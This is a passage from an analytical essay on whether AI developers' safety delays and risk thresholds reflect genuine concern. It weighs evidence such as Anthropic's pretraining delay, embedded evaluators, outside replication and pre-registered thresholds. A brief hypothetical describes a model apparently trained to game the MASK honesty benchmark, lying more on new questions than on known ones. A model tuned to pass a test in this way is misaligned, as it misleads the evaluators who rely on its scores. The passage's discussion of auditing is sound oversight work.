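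Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over a rival were three months, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic would lose as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have in a twelve-week delay in 2025. But during the delay it can still use the computing power to serve customers or to keep training its existing models.

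*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models to alignment and related projects. A company that wanted only the publicity could have announced a delay without moving those people. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. This wait directly slows the automated research that Anthropic's own threshold concerns.

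The delay also has commercial explanations. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days before the announcement. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, which suggests that the delay pleased investors and was not much of a sacrifice. Congress was also about to change hands, and lawmakers were calling for restrictions. A Fudan University analysis of an earlier Anthropic initiative describes a safety narrative that "reinforces its market position". In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he doesn't think an earlier proposal for a global slowdown was genuine.

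Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word for the original schedule. A company whose data centre or training data wasn't ready would postpone training too, and could claim credit for the delay. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, the last day of the month in which training was due to begin. An announcement in October, with a date and a list of the work to finish first, would have been better evidence.

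Events in January could be stronger evidence. If a rival has released a better model by then and Anthropic's shares have fallen, a company that had delayed for the sake of its reputation would want to start training. If a careful company would extend the delay in those circumstances 20% of the time and a self-interested one 2% of the time, an extension would multiply the odds of genuine concern by ten, far more than any of the pauses so far. Mowshowitz warns that the company's reasons may remain hidden even then, because Anthropic's hands are sometimes forced "in ways that are not obvious".

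Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Predictable rules would reduce the risk, but they would also make restraint weaker evidence of motive, because a company that slows down to follow a rule reveals little about what it would have done without one. Choices that went beyond the rule would still be evidence of motive.

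### Better evidence and who could get it

Published frameworks and pauses show outsiders what a company did. Evidence about how it made the decision would separate the motives much faster.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Whether staff looked at costs or the next model's scores before placing a threshold | Courts, the California Attorney General, legislators with subpoena powers, the company's board |
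| Whistleblowers | Pressure on the people who test models | Employees themselves, and the officials or reporters they contact |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether the company's verdicts match the raw results | Groups the company invites, or that a law requires it to admit |
| Outside replication | Whether published scores hold up | Anyone with access to the model; government testers for unreleased models |
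| Thresholds registered before testing | Whether the company moved the line after seeing the score | The company, immediately; a regulator could require it |

Internal documents could be decisive because they record the order of events. Suppose a company drafts a threshold that its next model would cross, estimates the cost of the safeguards, and then writes a second draft that the model would not cross. That sequence would be very hard to explain as honest learning. But people seldom write such things down. If a cost-avoiding company leaves a damaging document 10% of the time, and an honest one leaves an equally damaging-looking document 0.1% of the time, finding one multiplies the odds of cost avoidance by 100. Finding none reduces the odds by only about 10%, so the absence of such documents is weak evidence of honesty.

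Lawsuits may reveal some of these documents. Anthropic is now a public company, so shareholders who believe it misled them about a threshold could sue and ask a court for the company's records. Such a case could concern, for example, the statement about automated research in Anthropic's share prospectus.

Employees can describe undocumented pressures, as Karnofsky did. An employee who reported a specific verdict against the company's wishes would take a greater personal risk than he did. The account would be more convincing if it included details that others could check.

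Recruits' stated reasons for joining, which Amodei relies on in his account of the race to the top, are weaker evidence. Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit have an incentive to praise a company's responsible practices.

Embedded evaluators are the most promising recent source of evidence, since they work inside a company and can see raw results. OpenAI began a pilot on 16 November 2026, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest, and the publication of findings.

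Earlier outside reviews have found things the companies might not have found themselves. METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during the review that followed the Hugging Face breach. METR also estimated Anthropic's speed from internal data and staff interviews, and attributed much of the increase to AI. This broadly supports Anthropic's conclusion that it had met its threshold for automated research, although the baselines differ. METR compared the pace with a year earlier, while the threshold uses the fastest extended period without much help from AI.

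Outside evaluations are not yet designed to uncover motives. OpenAI's assessors study models and safeguards, and the published scope does not include how the company chose its thresholds. The companies also invite the evaluators, who may want to be invited back. People already move between developers and the groups that assess them, though cooling-off periods can help with conflicts of interest. Under Amodei's proposed law, a company would no longer choose whether to let evaluators in.

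Evaluators could test for bias by reaching their own verdict before they see the company's. Honest disagreements about ambiguous evidence should go both ways. Suppose the company judged its models less dangerous than the evaluators did in all of eight disagreements. If either direction were equally likely, this would happen by chance only once in 256 times. Bias would be the most obvious explanation, although a difference in method that always pushed scores the same way could also cause it. Evaluators could check for that by scoring a few models with the company's method. Collecting enough disagreements at one company would take years, since a developer makes only a few important verdicts a year, but evaluators could combine results from several companies.

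Outside replication takes less work. A university researcher could spend an afternoon putting MASK's 1,000 questions to any Grok model on sale, and could also write 1,000 new questions of the same kind. If the model lied on 49% of the old questions and 65% of the new ones, xAI would probably have trained it for the test. Replication works less well for hacking and biology, because the version on sale has safeguards that hide what the model can do, and because publishing a good test of weapons knowledge could be dangerous. Government testers and vetted users of special access programmes can get around some of these limits.

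Registering a threshold before testing would address the suspicion about revisions most directly. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's main measure before the trial starts, so that they can't choose a flattering one afterwards. A developer would write down its tests, the number of attempts it will allow the model, the baseline for comparison, the score that counts as crossing the threshold, and the obligations that follow. It would give this document to an outside body before it finishes training the model.

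If the details are too dangerous to share, the company can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one word does. When the company later shows the document to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the code to confirm that the text is the original. This keeps the tests secret from the public while letting the auditor notice if the company has moved the threshold.

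OpenAI partly did this with Astra, since it had already published the definition it used, though not the tests that would decide the matter. Registration would not stop a company from choosing a high threshold, or from arguing afterwards that the threshold did not apply, as xAI did with its coding model. But the company would at least have to make that argument publicly, about a rule it wrote before it knew the score.

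A developer could start registering its thresholds with its next model, and the expense would be trivial compared with a training run. It would lose the freedom to adjust a threshold late. An honest company might want that freedom because tests sometimes turn out to be faulty, but it could keep most of it by publishing a correction next to the original threshold.
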